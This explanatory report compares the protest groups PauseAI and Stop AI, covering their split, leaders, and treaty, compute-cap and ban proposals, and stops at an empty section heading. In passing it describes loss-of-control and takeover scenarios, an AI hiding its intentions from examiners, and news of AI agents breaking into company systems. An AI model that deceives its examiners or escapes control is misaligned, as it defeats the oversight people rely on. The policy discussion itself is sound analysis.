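# PauseAI's temporary pause and Stop AI's permanent ban on advanced AI

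## The two groups and how they separated

PauseAI wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until researchers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Stop AI wants governments to ban such systems permanently, and names no safety finding that would justify lifting the ban.

PauseAI and Stop AI are protest groups that formed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and now has branches on several continents. Stop AI began in San Francisco in 2024, and its two best-known founders came from PauseAI. Both groups fear that a company may build an AI more capable than people and then lose control of it, which could at worst lead to human extinction. They disagree about whether anyone could ever remove that danger and whether campaigners should break the law to draw attention to it.

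### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Stop AI often uses "AGI" for any smarter-than-human system, so its demand to ban AGI also covers superintelligence. PauseAI more often refers to "frontier" models, meaning the largest general-purpose systems at any given time.

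The control problem is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people does what they intend and can be stopped. Many researchers call it the alignment problem. Morgan (2026), in a report on Stop AI for the magazine UnHerd, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a very powerful AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and does so even where that means eliminating human beings. The AI need not be malicious to do this. A badly chosen goal does limited damage in a weak system because people notice and switch it off, but the worry is that they could not switch off a more powerful one.

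Researchers disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. PauseAI's *FAQ*, parts of which date from the time of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, gives an average estimate of 30% among AI safety researchers, with a range of 2% to 97%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI acknowledges that self-selection may skew both sets of figures, since people who fear AI go into safety research and people who are optimistic about it go into building it.

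Any rule against "the most powerful" systems also needs a way to identify them before developers finish building them. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A computer's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the training compute is 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days, so a cap on training compute is different from a cap on the size of a data centre. Compute is a rough guide to ability, because better methods get more out of the same number of operations, but it is useful because outsiders can estimate it in advance from chips and running time.

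### From the pause letter to the break

The call for a pause is older than either group. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts, including Elon Musk, signed it, but the laboratories did not pause.

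Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, took up the idea. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, he put his job on hold, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The letter had called first on the laboratories to pause for six months, whereas PauseAI called on governments for a pause that would last until developers could build the systems safely. Meindertsma told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the present course was too dangerous and that a pause would buy time. The Future of Life Institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Fortune, 2026).

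Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, the future founders of Stop AI, met through PauseAI. On a test version of its website, PauseAI listed Reichstadter as head of its "Mass Mobilization Team", which helped people set up local groups. He had also staged confrontational protests for other causes. In 2022 he went on hunger strike for two weeks over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. He then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and said in a video from the bridge that "civil resistance works".

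On 12 February 2024 PauseAI held a protest at OpenAI in San Francisco with "No AGI", an informal campaign that had formed around a social media hashtag. The announced demand was a pause. PauseAI now lists the protest among its milestones without naming No AGI. Stop AI grew out of that hashtag, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025 by the AI newsletter Transformer. Transformer also reports that PauseAI organised one of its 2024 protests with Kirchner.

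Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI later in 2024. *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, also lists Remmelt Ellen as a founder, though Morgan describes Ellen as an adviser.

PauseAI told Transformer that its leaders "did not allow" the two men "to do illegal direct actions", so the men started a group that would allow them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." She objected to their pushing for civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law, without violence, to press for political change, and accepting the legal consequences. PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law.

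Stop AI's side of the story differs mainly in tone. According to Morgan, who spoke at length with Reichstadter, Reichstadter and Kirchner bonded over civil resistance, found that PauseAI did not permit it, and formed a new group. Morgan does not describe anyone being expelled. Stop AI argues on its website that non-violent movements can reach their goals quickly once enough people cooperate. Morgan compares its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British climate groups known for blocking roads and courting arrest. In their interview with Consistently Candid, the founders also discussed why they wanted a stop "and not just a pause".

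Every account gives tactics, rather than the goal, as the reason for the split. PauseAI's word alone would be weak evidence for this, because it had good reason both times it spoke to stress that it had turned lawbreakers away. Its statement to Transformer came days after a threat to OpenAI's staff, and Elmore's remark to Goldman came days after a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But Reichstadter had no such reason, and the account Morgan gives after talking to him also attributes the split to tactics.

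The two groups probably disagreed about the goal before they separated. "No AGI" is a demand with no end date, and PauseAI was willing to protest outside OpenAI beside people who made it. The alliance ended over a plan to break the law, and once Stop AI's founders had their own organisation, they made the permanent ban its programme. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The argument about tactics continues. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described in December 2026 a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures.

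After the split, the groups also drifted apart socially. Elmore and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, both came from the established AI safety community and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources and that funds much AI safety research. Stop AI's supporters have treated that community as an opponent. In February 2025, one supporter climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chairs a trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic, a murderer. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI.

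### Who leads them, and how many they are

The name PauseAI covers several organisations. PauseAI Global (2026) describes itself in its charter as a federation that coordinates informal local groups and more formal chapters but leaves them "significant local autonomy". Its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, who used to run the French branch. Meindertsma held the post before him, according to an older PauseAI staff page, and now chairs the board. Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British branch, PauseAI UK. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked on wild animal welfare.

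The name PauseAI shares with PauseAI US has caused trouble. In about September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A recipient posted the email on the forum LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The chief executive objected to attacks on people's character, calling them contrary to PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. In a post that one reader quoted in reply, Elmore wrote that working for AI companies and defending them are both wrong, and that there is no polite way to say so.

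Readers disagreed about the decision. Some thought it absurd to forbid judgements of character, since people's harmful actions are good evidence of their character. Others welcomed the distance, including one who had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because Elmore's approach seemed to have PauseAI's approval. This second break makes PauseAI's account of the first easier to believe, because PauseAI and PauseAI US fell out over conduct even though both were campaigning for a pause.

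Stop AI has changed leaders more often. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI says it removed him. That autumn, its members elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Hall began to broaden the group's message beyond extinction because he thought people who get too scared shut down. Kirchner objected. Stop AI expelled him in November after he allegedly struck Hall, and he then disappeared. By April 2026, the group had five co-leaders. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that the group was still concentrating on protests at AI companies' San Francisco headquarters.

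PauseAI's size depends on whether one counts members, signatures or sign-ups. In September 2025 it reported over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and more than 700 signatures on its public statement. Around 60 volunteers had attended its first training conference in London that June, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, a London newspaper article published in September, that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the British campaign within days, after news of AI agents breaking into companies' systems and public warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller recalled that only two people, himself included, had come to the first British protest in 2023.

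Signing up on a website takes a minute, so the September figure is weak evidence of how many of these people will attend or organise a meeting. Money is also a constraint. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) judged in November 2026 that grassroots groups had received far less money than other parts of the AI safety field.

There is less evidence about Stop AI, but it points to a much smaller and more local group than PauseAI. Stop AI has five co-leaders, and *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows two weekly meetings, each in a bar. The group has had far more press attention than those numbers would suggest, largely because of its confrontations with OpenAI.

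### The "anti-AI" label

Journalists often call both groups "anti-AI", as Fortune did in the headline of Goldman's article. PauseAI objects to the label. When Transformer published its guide, supporters complained about the word, and one insisted that PauseAI is "anti-AGI", which is "COMPLETELY different". Transformer then amended the article to clarify that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI.

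PauseAI makes a fair case that it does not want to ban all AI. According to its FAQ, the pause would apply only to the development of the largest general-purpose systems, and almost all existing AI would stay legal. PauseAI also says that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists and that many work in AI development. But the most widely used chatbots are general-purpose systems close to the frontier, so a pause on training would hold back more powerful successors, though the current products would stay on sale.

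Stop AI's demands fit the label better, though not exactly. In 2025 it called on the US government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company building AGI and "permanently ban the development of AGI". Read literally, the ban would not cover programs that screen X-rays or filter spam. But closing the companies, unlike PauseAI's proposal, would also end the ordinary products they sell, including ChatGPT.

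Some of Stop AI's organisers care less about where AI stops being general than about who controls it. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of its leadership council, told Morgan that "we have corporations running the world" and that for her the campaign was about being anti-establishment. She said she wanted people from every walk of life to stand up to billionaires and demand that they not build harmful technologies against the public's wishes. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, made a related point to Goldman about the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century. He thinks they had nothing against technology as such, and turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about how employers were introducing it.

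## PauseAI's proposal for an international pause

PauseAI wants governments to agree to its pause in a treaty. A new agency would decide which large models developers may train and release, and it would do so until researchers and governments had met PauseAI's two conditions, safety and democratic control. The agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The proposal has no end date, so the pause would be permanent if nobody ever met the conditions.

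### How the proposal has changed

In October 2024, PauseAI asked for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (PauseAI, 2024). In February 2025, it replaced this with a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). In September 2025, it removed "temporary" from its public statement because some people thought the word implied that researchers would soon solve the safety problem. PauseAI said its position had not changed.

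The current proposal is a later text that PauseAI (2026) had published by April 2026. It calls the agency the AI Safety Agency and gives countries a new power to veto the release of superhuman systems.

PauseAI also changed its mind about how to get a treaty. In 2024 it expected national leaders to agree on one at a summit, like the one Britain hosted in 2023, and wanted every UN member state to sign. By February 2025 there had been three summits, and PauseAI complained that none had produced anything legally binding. It asked for a faster treaty process that involved both the United States and China and that no single country could veto, but it still wanted all countries to support the result. These aims conflict, because a treaty that takes effect over a country's objection lacks that country's support, and a country outside the treaty could host the training it forbids. The 2025 text doesn't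 propose a procedure that would meet all the requirements.

### What developers could not train

The agency would have to approve training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gives the example of 1 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that developers adjust during training. Above a much higher threshold, developers could train a general-purpose system only if they could guarantee its safety. In 2024, PauseAI applied this stricter rule to any system with more than 10¹² (a trillion) parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's.

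The 2025 version kept both numbers but replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the capability threshold stayed about the same. The numbers match the frontier of early 2023, although the phrase "the most powerful general AI systems" suggests the current one.

Today's leading models far exceed that limit. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a paper Meindertsma co-wrote on how to enforce a pause, reports that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. If the largest training runs have kept to that rate since GPT-4's release in March 2023, they now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 500 times PauseAI's limit. This is only an extrapolation,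 since companies rarely publish the real figures. Models have also become more capable. In September 2025 PauseAI noted that OpenAI's new GPT-5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, and that the length of such tasks was doubling every seven months or faster.

A treaty with these limits would therefore be stricter than a freeze at AI's present level. A company could not train even a modest improvement on GPT-4 without guaranteeing its safety. If governments took the example of 1 billion parameters literally, even a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, would need approval. PauseAI may be right that most future models would stay legal, but developers of many small ones would first need permission from an international agency.

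Some other campaigners would set lower limits. If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a halt, includes a draft treaty. *Article IV* of the treaty would let developers train without oversight only below 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of PauseAI's compute limit. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an international agency could presume approval for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

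PauseAI exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It does not define "narrow", because companies would have strong reasons to stretch any definition, and relies on the three limits instead. In the 2025 text, these limits define what a general model is, so a weather-forecasting model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP would count as general even though it did only one thing.

### How inspectors would find forbidden training

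Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. PauseAI proposes that inspectors track the chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and chip factories, trace payments and reward whistleblowers. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track those chips from the factory.

Al Ramiah and colleagues give a more detailed plan, in which manufacturers would build limits into the chips, such as a cap on the number of operations. Registers would record who bought each chip and where it went, and governments would add export controls and production quotas. They compare this to income tax, where employers withhold money in advance and auditors look for evasion afterwards. They concede that some of the tools are not yet ready for use, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

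The paper also cites 10²⁰ FLOP/s as a possible capacity threshold for computing clusters. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours. Inspectors who visited once a year could easily miss a forbidden run, so they would need continuous records or limits inside the chips.

A fixed limit also weakens over time, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. If the same rate applied to general-purpose models, blocking the same abilities after three years would require a limit 16 times lower, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before.

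They would not use such tests to trigger the pause directly, because tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. PauseAI's third limit, however, is based on a model's abilities. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, an undated page on its website, PauseAI explains that it added this limit to catch small but dangerous models. It admits that the limit is tricky to enforce, because it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

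Developers can also improve a system without training a bigger one. Daniel Tan, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that PauseAI designed its proposal when progress came from larger training runs, but that more progress now comes from inference-time compute, the computing a model does while it answers. A company could use this to get better results from a model it had trained before the treaty. PauseAI says it also supports a pause on such improvements, but concedes that software is harder to trace than hardware. Tan's objection is a good one, because a pause that covered only training would slow progress less now than it would have in 2023.

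### The conditions for resuming

PauseAI describes the safety condition in several ways. The 2024 and 2025 proposals require developers to guarantee safety. In its FAQ, PauseAI refers to "provably safe AI". On its page about the risks of a pause, it asks for "a good enough consensus" that researchers know how to build aligned AI, however powerful the AI is.

Proof is a stricter standard than expert consensus, which can form while some uncertainty remains. Aviation regulators can approve an aircraft without a proof because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but nobody has such records for superintelligence. A pause might last years if ending it required a consensus, and it might never end if a proof were required.

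The second condition is democratic control. PauseAI argues that a superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country to control. In the 2026 text, PauseAI adds a veto procedure under which "a sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could block the release of a superhuman system even if it was safe. The coalition could also object to the instructions or values that the developers had given the system.

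In its 2024 and 2025 proposals, PauseAI then considers the possibility that nobody can solve the control problem, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". The pause would last until someone showed that safe superintelligence was possible, so nobody would have to prove it impossible. The pause could therefore become permanent without any government deciding that it should.

Like PauseAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against superintelligence, expects a long wait. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI proposes a similar halt and warns that it "could mean decades".

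### A global pause that countries could start alone

PauseAI wants a global pause because it does not expect any country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long if others carry on. AI companies make the same argument. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the companies wanted the government to help verify any slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

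Yet in 2024 and 2025 PauseAI wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now". It named the United States, and California in particular, because almost all the leading companies are there. This is hard to reconcile with its page on the risks, where PauseAI warns that a national pause could let worse actors reach AGI first and might then be worse than no pause. The two positions are consistent only if the national pause is short and the United States gets a treaty before others catch up. PauseAI does not say how long the national pause would last.

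PauseAI's leaders have since made the demand more definite. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes (mid-2026), describes it as a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause". They also call the pause an instrument for preventing catastrophe and say they would drop it if a better one appeared.

Other advocates take the same view of unilateral action. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026, mocks opponents who keep attacking a unilateral pause that almost nobody wants. It quotes David Krueger, a speaker at protests for a pause, who wants company leaders to agree to stop if their competitors do. The United States and China would then make the same agreement, leading to an international pause. PauseAI's French branch made the same point by planning a march from the American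 embassy to the Chinese one, as described in Boero (2026), *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*.

Much then depends on China. PauseAI argues that a government so intent on control has more reason than most to fear an uncontrollable technology. It also says that China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Da Rui and Fournes add that in 2025 China's AI safety framework listed loss of control among the risks it tracks. But they also mention reports that Beijing is preparing to spend $295 billion on data centres. PauseAI has no organised group in Asia. A government can easily acknowledge a risk without acting on it, so this evidence shows that China might be willing to talk, but not that it would stop.

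The Australian Institute of International Affairs' 2026 essay *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that states will not restrain a technology they connect with survival and military advantage. Da Rui and Fournes reply that believing the race is unstoppable helps to keep it going, and that governments will act when voters reward them for it. By their own account, though, a pause would need public pressure, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a finished technical plan and a movement ready to exploit a sudden crisis. The governments that signed would then have to enforce it. PauseAI thinks economic sanctions may be enough against countries that refuse to comply, but says military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

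### Whether a pause could backfire

Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely because safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. PauseAI answers that the agency could approve some larger runs for research if it could assure their safety. That answer is partly circular, because researchers may need those experiments to learn how to assure safety. But Belrose's objection is also weaker now, because companies have already trained models far stronger than GPT-4, and researchers could go on studying them during a pause.

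Belrose's second concern is a fast takeoff, in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and puts immense power in a few hands. A pause could cause one by creating a "hardware overhang". Chips would keep improving while training was paused, and developers would use all the improvements at once when it resumed. PauseAI quotes Belrose as saying that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow to 16 times its starting level in ten years and 256 times in twenty. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains that such a jump would be dangerous because gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in simpler systems first.

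PauseAI would pause the relevant hardware improvements as well, and would not let training resume until researchers knew how to make AI safe at any level of power. If they knew that, a sudden jump in AI capabilities would do little harm. But governments might lift the pause early under commercial or military pressure, and the jump would then come before researchers knew how to make AI safe.

Belrose also expects a pause to push research underground or into countries with looser rules. PauseAI replies that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the chip supply to keep chips from uncooperative states. It thinks that secret groups outside government would need at least a decade longer than the big technology companies to train an AGI, and that a ban would remove the commercial reward for trying. PauseAI's reply depends on a supply chain that other countries have strong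 reasons to copy, so it is stronger for a five-year pause than for a thirty-year one.

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* accused Belrose of attacking a straw man. The commenter said the pause was meant to last until stronger international regulation was ready, not to be a temporary measure by a few countries. The reply was that the two seemed to be the same. They differ only if the first countries to pause get the others to join.

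PauseAI's answer about compromise is its weakest. It expects politicians to change its plan and accepts that a poorly enforced international pause might be worse than none. It responds by trying to be consistent and clear about what it wants. That may influence a negotiation, but governments will write the treaty, and campaigners who have spent years demanding a pause may find it hard to oppose a bad one.

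### Whether a pause would ever end

PauseAI accepts that a pause could last too long. It mentions Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI might eventually make all AI development taboo, depriving people of AI's benefits, including its help against other dangers. To prevent this, PauseAI proposes stating in advance when development should resume.

A 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives reasons to doubt that this would work. It compares moratoria on other technologies and finds that they tend either to end quickly or to become law. In 1974, scientists voluntarily halted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, but they soon resumed it. A 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous was also brief. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and it is unclear whether governments will ever lift their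 bans on human cloning. The essay puts the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%.

A temporary pause could become permanent even if governments did not intend that at the start. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months, and the suspension grew into a plan to abandon nuclear power. The essay predicts that an AI pause will go the same way because an advanced AI might hide its intentions from the people examining it. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions, and according to the essay, probably nobody will for decades. The overhang would also make a pause harder to lift, because the longer it lasted, the bigger the jump in AI capabilities that governments would fear on ending it.

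The author also argues that a pause does more harm and less good the longer it lasts. Each extra year of safety research would add less than the one before, while people kept waiting for the wealth and medical treatments that AI might bring. Enforcement would become more intrusive as computing became cheaper. If human-level AI eventually needed only 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost about $1 million in 2023, inspectors could no longer focus on large data centres. The author concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

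PauseAI accepts part of this reasoning. It predicts that developers will one day be able to train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on a home computer. To prepare for that, it suggests limiting the publication of training methods and holding back advances in chips. In its 2024 and 2025 texts, it compares the publication limits to government bans on illegal pornography. Such measures would affect many people who had never trained a large model.

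One reader of the essay thought a global police state extremely unlikely, because people and states would rather give up the pause than live under one. This answers the prediction of tyranny well, but it implies that a long pause would probably collapse. Another reader compared a pause to a ban on nuclear tests that still allows laboratory work, because research would continue and developers could build the systems that experts found safe. The author answered that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all, but had no objection to permanent rules against dangerous AI if anyone knew how to write them. Other supporters of a pause point out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This comparison holds as long as dangerous training needs a large data centre.

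The historical cases support the claim that a pause could last. The scientists who stopped recombinant DNA research did so voluntarily and could start again when they chose. PauseAI's treaty would bind governments, which makes it more like the 1963 test ban. The test ban also shows that a lasting moratorium can be justified, since nuclear tests in the atmosphere did not become safe. If the control problem stays unsolved, PauseAI wants the pause to continue indefinitely. A harder case for PauseAI would arise if most experts came to believe that a system was safe but nobody could prove it. The pause would then end under the "good enough consensus" standard but not under the "provably safe" standard.

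## Stop AI's proposal for a permanent ban

Stop AI wrote its proposal in August 2024 and edited it in February 2025. The group wants governments to make companies stop all work on general-purpose AI, destroy their existing general-purpose models and never build another. No finding about safety would end the ban, so Stop AI does not have to choose between requiring proof and requiring expert consensus.

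Stop AI's main reason for making the ban permanent is that no experiment could show that a smarter-than-human AI would stay safe forever. It also believes that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", an objection that would apply even to a perfectly safe superintelligence.

### What companies would have to destroy

Stop AI counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4. GPT-4 could do tasks in many fields without being programmed for them, and Stop AI thinks a system with that ability could in principle learn to do AI research. It might then design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, produced a superintelligence. Stop AI thinks the point of no return comes when an AI can outdo the best human AI researchers. GPT-4 could not do that, so the threshold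 leaves a safety margin.

The margin makes Stop AI's proposed ban much broader than the phrase "ban AGI" suggests. Few researchers thought GPT-4 was an AGI in the usual sense, but Stop AI wants governments to destroy it and every later model that is at least as capable. PauseAI applied its own GPT-4 threshold only to new systems.

Destroying models is harder than halting their development. A company can delete the copies on its own servers, but some developers publish their models, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. Stop AI wants to ban the open-source release of large models, which would slow the spread of new copies, but the group does not explain how governments would find the copies people already have.

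Destroying the models would have one advantage over PauseAI's plan. It would close the gap that Tan found, because developers would have no old models left to improve, apart from any copies that officials missed. But it would deprive safety researchers of the systems they study. Stop AI would not regard this as much of a loss, because it calls AI safety "an illusion".

Under Stop AI's proposal, governments would disband companies devoted solely to general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would lose only their AI divisions. Stop AI wants governments to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and to cut off any company that tries to build general-purpose AI. PauseAI also wants inspectors to track chips, but the agency it proposes could permit a developer to train a large model, while Stop AI's proposal has no procedure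 for granting permission.

### The two compute caps

Stop AI adds a cap on training compute to its definition of general-purpose AI. As a first step, governments would destroy any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and ban the creation of new ones. Neural networks, which almost all modern AI systems use, are programs that learn from examples by adjusting their parameters. PauseAI's compute limit is the same.

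By the time Stop AI last edited the proposal, this cap already missed some of the models the group wanted to ban. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model used 37 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was roughly 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the cap. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 88.5% on the MMLU exam, where GPT-4 had scored about 86%.

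Stop AI wrote that better algorithms would eventually force the cap down, and as a precaution it proposed a second cap of 10¹² FLOP for any system that uses neural networks. The second cap is ten trillion times lower than the first. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for computer vision, GPT-4's abilities would fit under the lower cap after about 43 halvings, or 32 years. A permanent ban needs to allow for better algorithms because any fixed cap will eventually be too high.

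The ban would cover systems far weaker than GPT-4. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described LeNet-5, a small network that recognised handwritten digits. It had 340,908 connections, and they trained it on 60,000 images, going through the set 20 times. Each connection needs about six operations per image, two to produce an answer and four to correct the error. The total is 340,908 × 6 × 60,000 × 20, or about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP, which would make LeNet-5 illegal. Epoch AI, the research group that Stop AI cites for GPT-4's training compute, has published a similar estimate of 2.8 × 10¹².

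The lower cap would return neural networks to roughly the level of 1990. Epoch AI estimates that training TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, took about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, or 18 times the cap. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the current AI boom in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 470,000 times the cap. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, took about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP and would be allowed.

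Few networks in use today could meet the lower cap. A typical network for reading X-rays needs around 2 × 10¹⁰ operations to learn from one image, so it would reach the cap after about 50 images. The cap would therefore forbid X-ray programs, which a ban on AGI alone would allow.

Stop AI probably did not intend this. It wrote that the lower cap would still allow "some innovation of domain-specific AI tools". It also called 10¹² FLOP "1 teraFLOP" and described it as similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 "with 80 teraFLOPs". Watson's figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, while the cap is a total number of operations. Watson would have reached the cap in an eightieth of a second. Even if both figures were speeds, Watson's would be 80 times higher.

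A speed limit would be much less strict. A computer running at 10¹² FLOP/s would perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations in a year, enough to train AlexNet 68 times. It would need more than 300,000 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and a computer as fast as Watson would need about 4,000. Such a limit would allow narrow tools and keep any single machine far from the compute used to train GPT-4, which seems to be what Stop AI wanted. But developers could connect many machines, so governments would still have to limit the total compute. Many ordinary laptops already run faster than 10¹² FLOP/s.

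Tracking chips would not help enforce the lower cap as Stop AI wrote it. A good laptop can perform 10¹² operations in about a second, so inspectors would have to monitor what people did on ordinary computers. Enforcement would have to be this intrusive from the first day, whereas the 2023 essay on moratoria predicted it only after decades of falling computing costs.

Stop AI would slowly phase out the networks between the two caps, "to prevent infrastructure collapse". It adds that even a collapse is better than human extinction, so governments should act fast. That comparison makes sense for the most powerful models, if they threaten extinction, but it is much weaker for a spam filter, because removing one does little to reduce the risk.

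### Generated media and jobs

Several of the demands concern harms that AI already causes. Stop AI wants governments to ban the creation and use of all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and to destroy any that already exist. Its reasons include faked statements by politicians, scams, pornography that uses the faces of children or of people who have not consented, and companies' use of artists' work without permission.

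This ban has no size threshold. It could cover a program that translates letters, because it generates text, and one that reads web pages aloud to blind people, because it generates audio. Even NETtalk, which would fall under the lower compute cap, could be illegal because it produced speech. Governments could prohibit fraud and sexual deepfakes without banning any of these programs. However, Stop AI's broader complaint is that people can no longer tell what is real, and a law against particular kinds of fakes would not fully solve that.

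Stop AI points out that its readers cannot even be sure that a person wrote the proposal, but the same problem makes the ban hard to enforce. Officials ordered to destroy all AI-generated text would have this trouble with every document they examined, and they would destroy some human work by mistake. The ban is also hard to reconcile with another of Stop AI's demands, that AI must never infringe on free speech, since the ban would stop people from publishing lawful words and pictures because of how they made them.

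To protect jobs, Stop AI would let each profession vote on AI tools. If most of a profession's members voted against using a tool for a given purpose, the government would ban that use throughout the profession. The rule would cover both narrow and general tools. Ideally, Stop AI would like every profession to unionise to hold these votes.

Unions already negotiate over AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won a contract that stops Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI but lets writers use it if the studio agrees. Stop AI's rule would go further, because it would bind members who had voted to keep the tool and employers who had not signed a contract. Customers and patients would have no vote. Radiologists could exclude a scan-reading program to protect their jobs, even if it found more tumours.

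Stop AI would also ban AI in mass surveillance and censorship. For systems that misclassify people because of biased training data, it proposes a ban only where the harm in a particular field outweighs the benefit. Its example is an insurer whose AI wrongly rejects claims because of a person's race, age, sex or health. Stop AI is therefore willing to weigh harm against benefit for some narrow uses of AI, but not for general-purpose models, because it thinks no benefit could compensate for extinction.

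### An agency that must believe control is impossible

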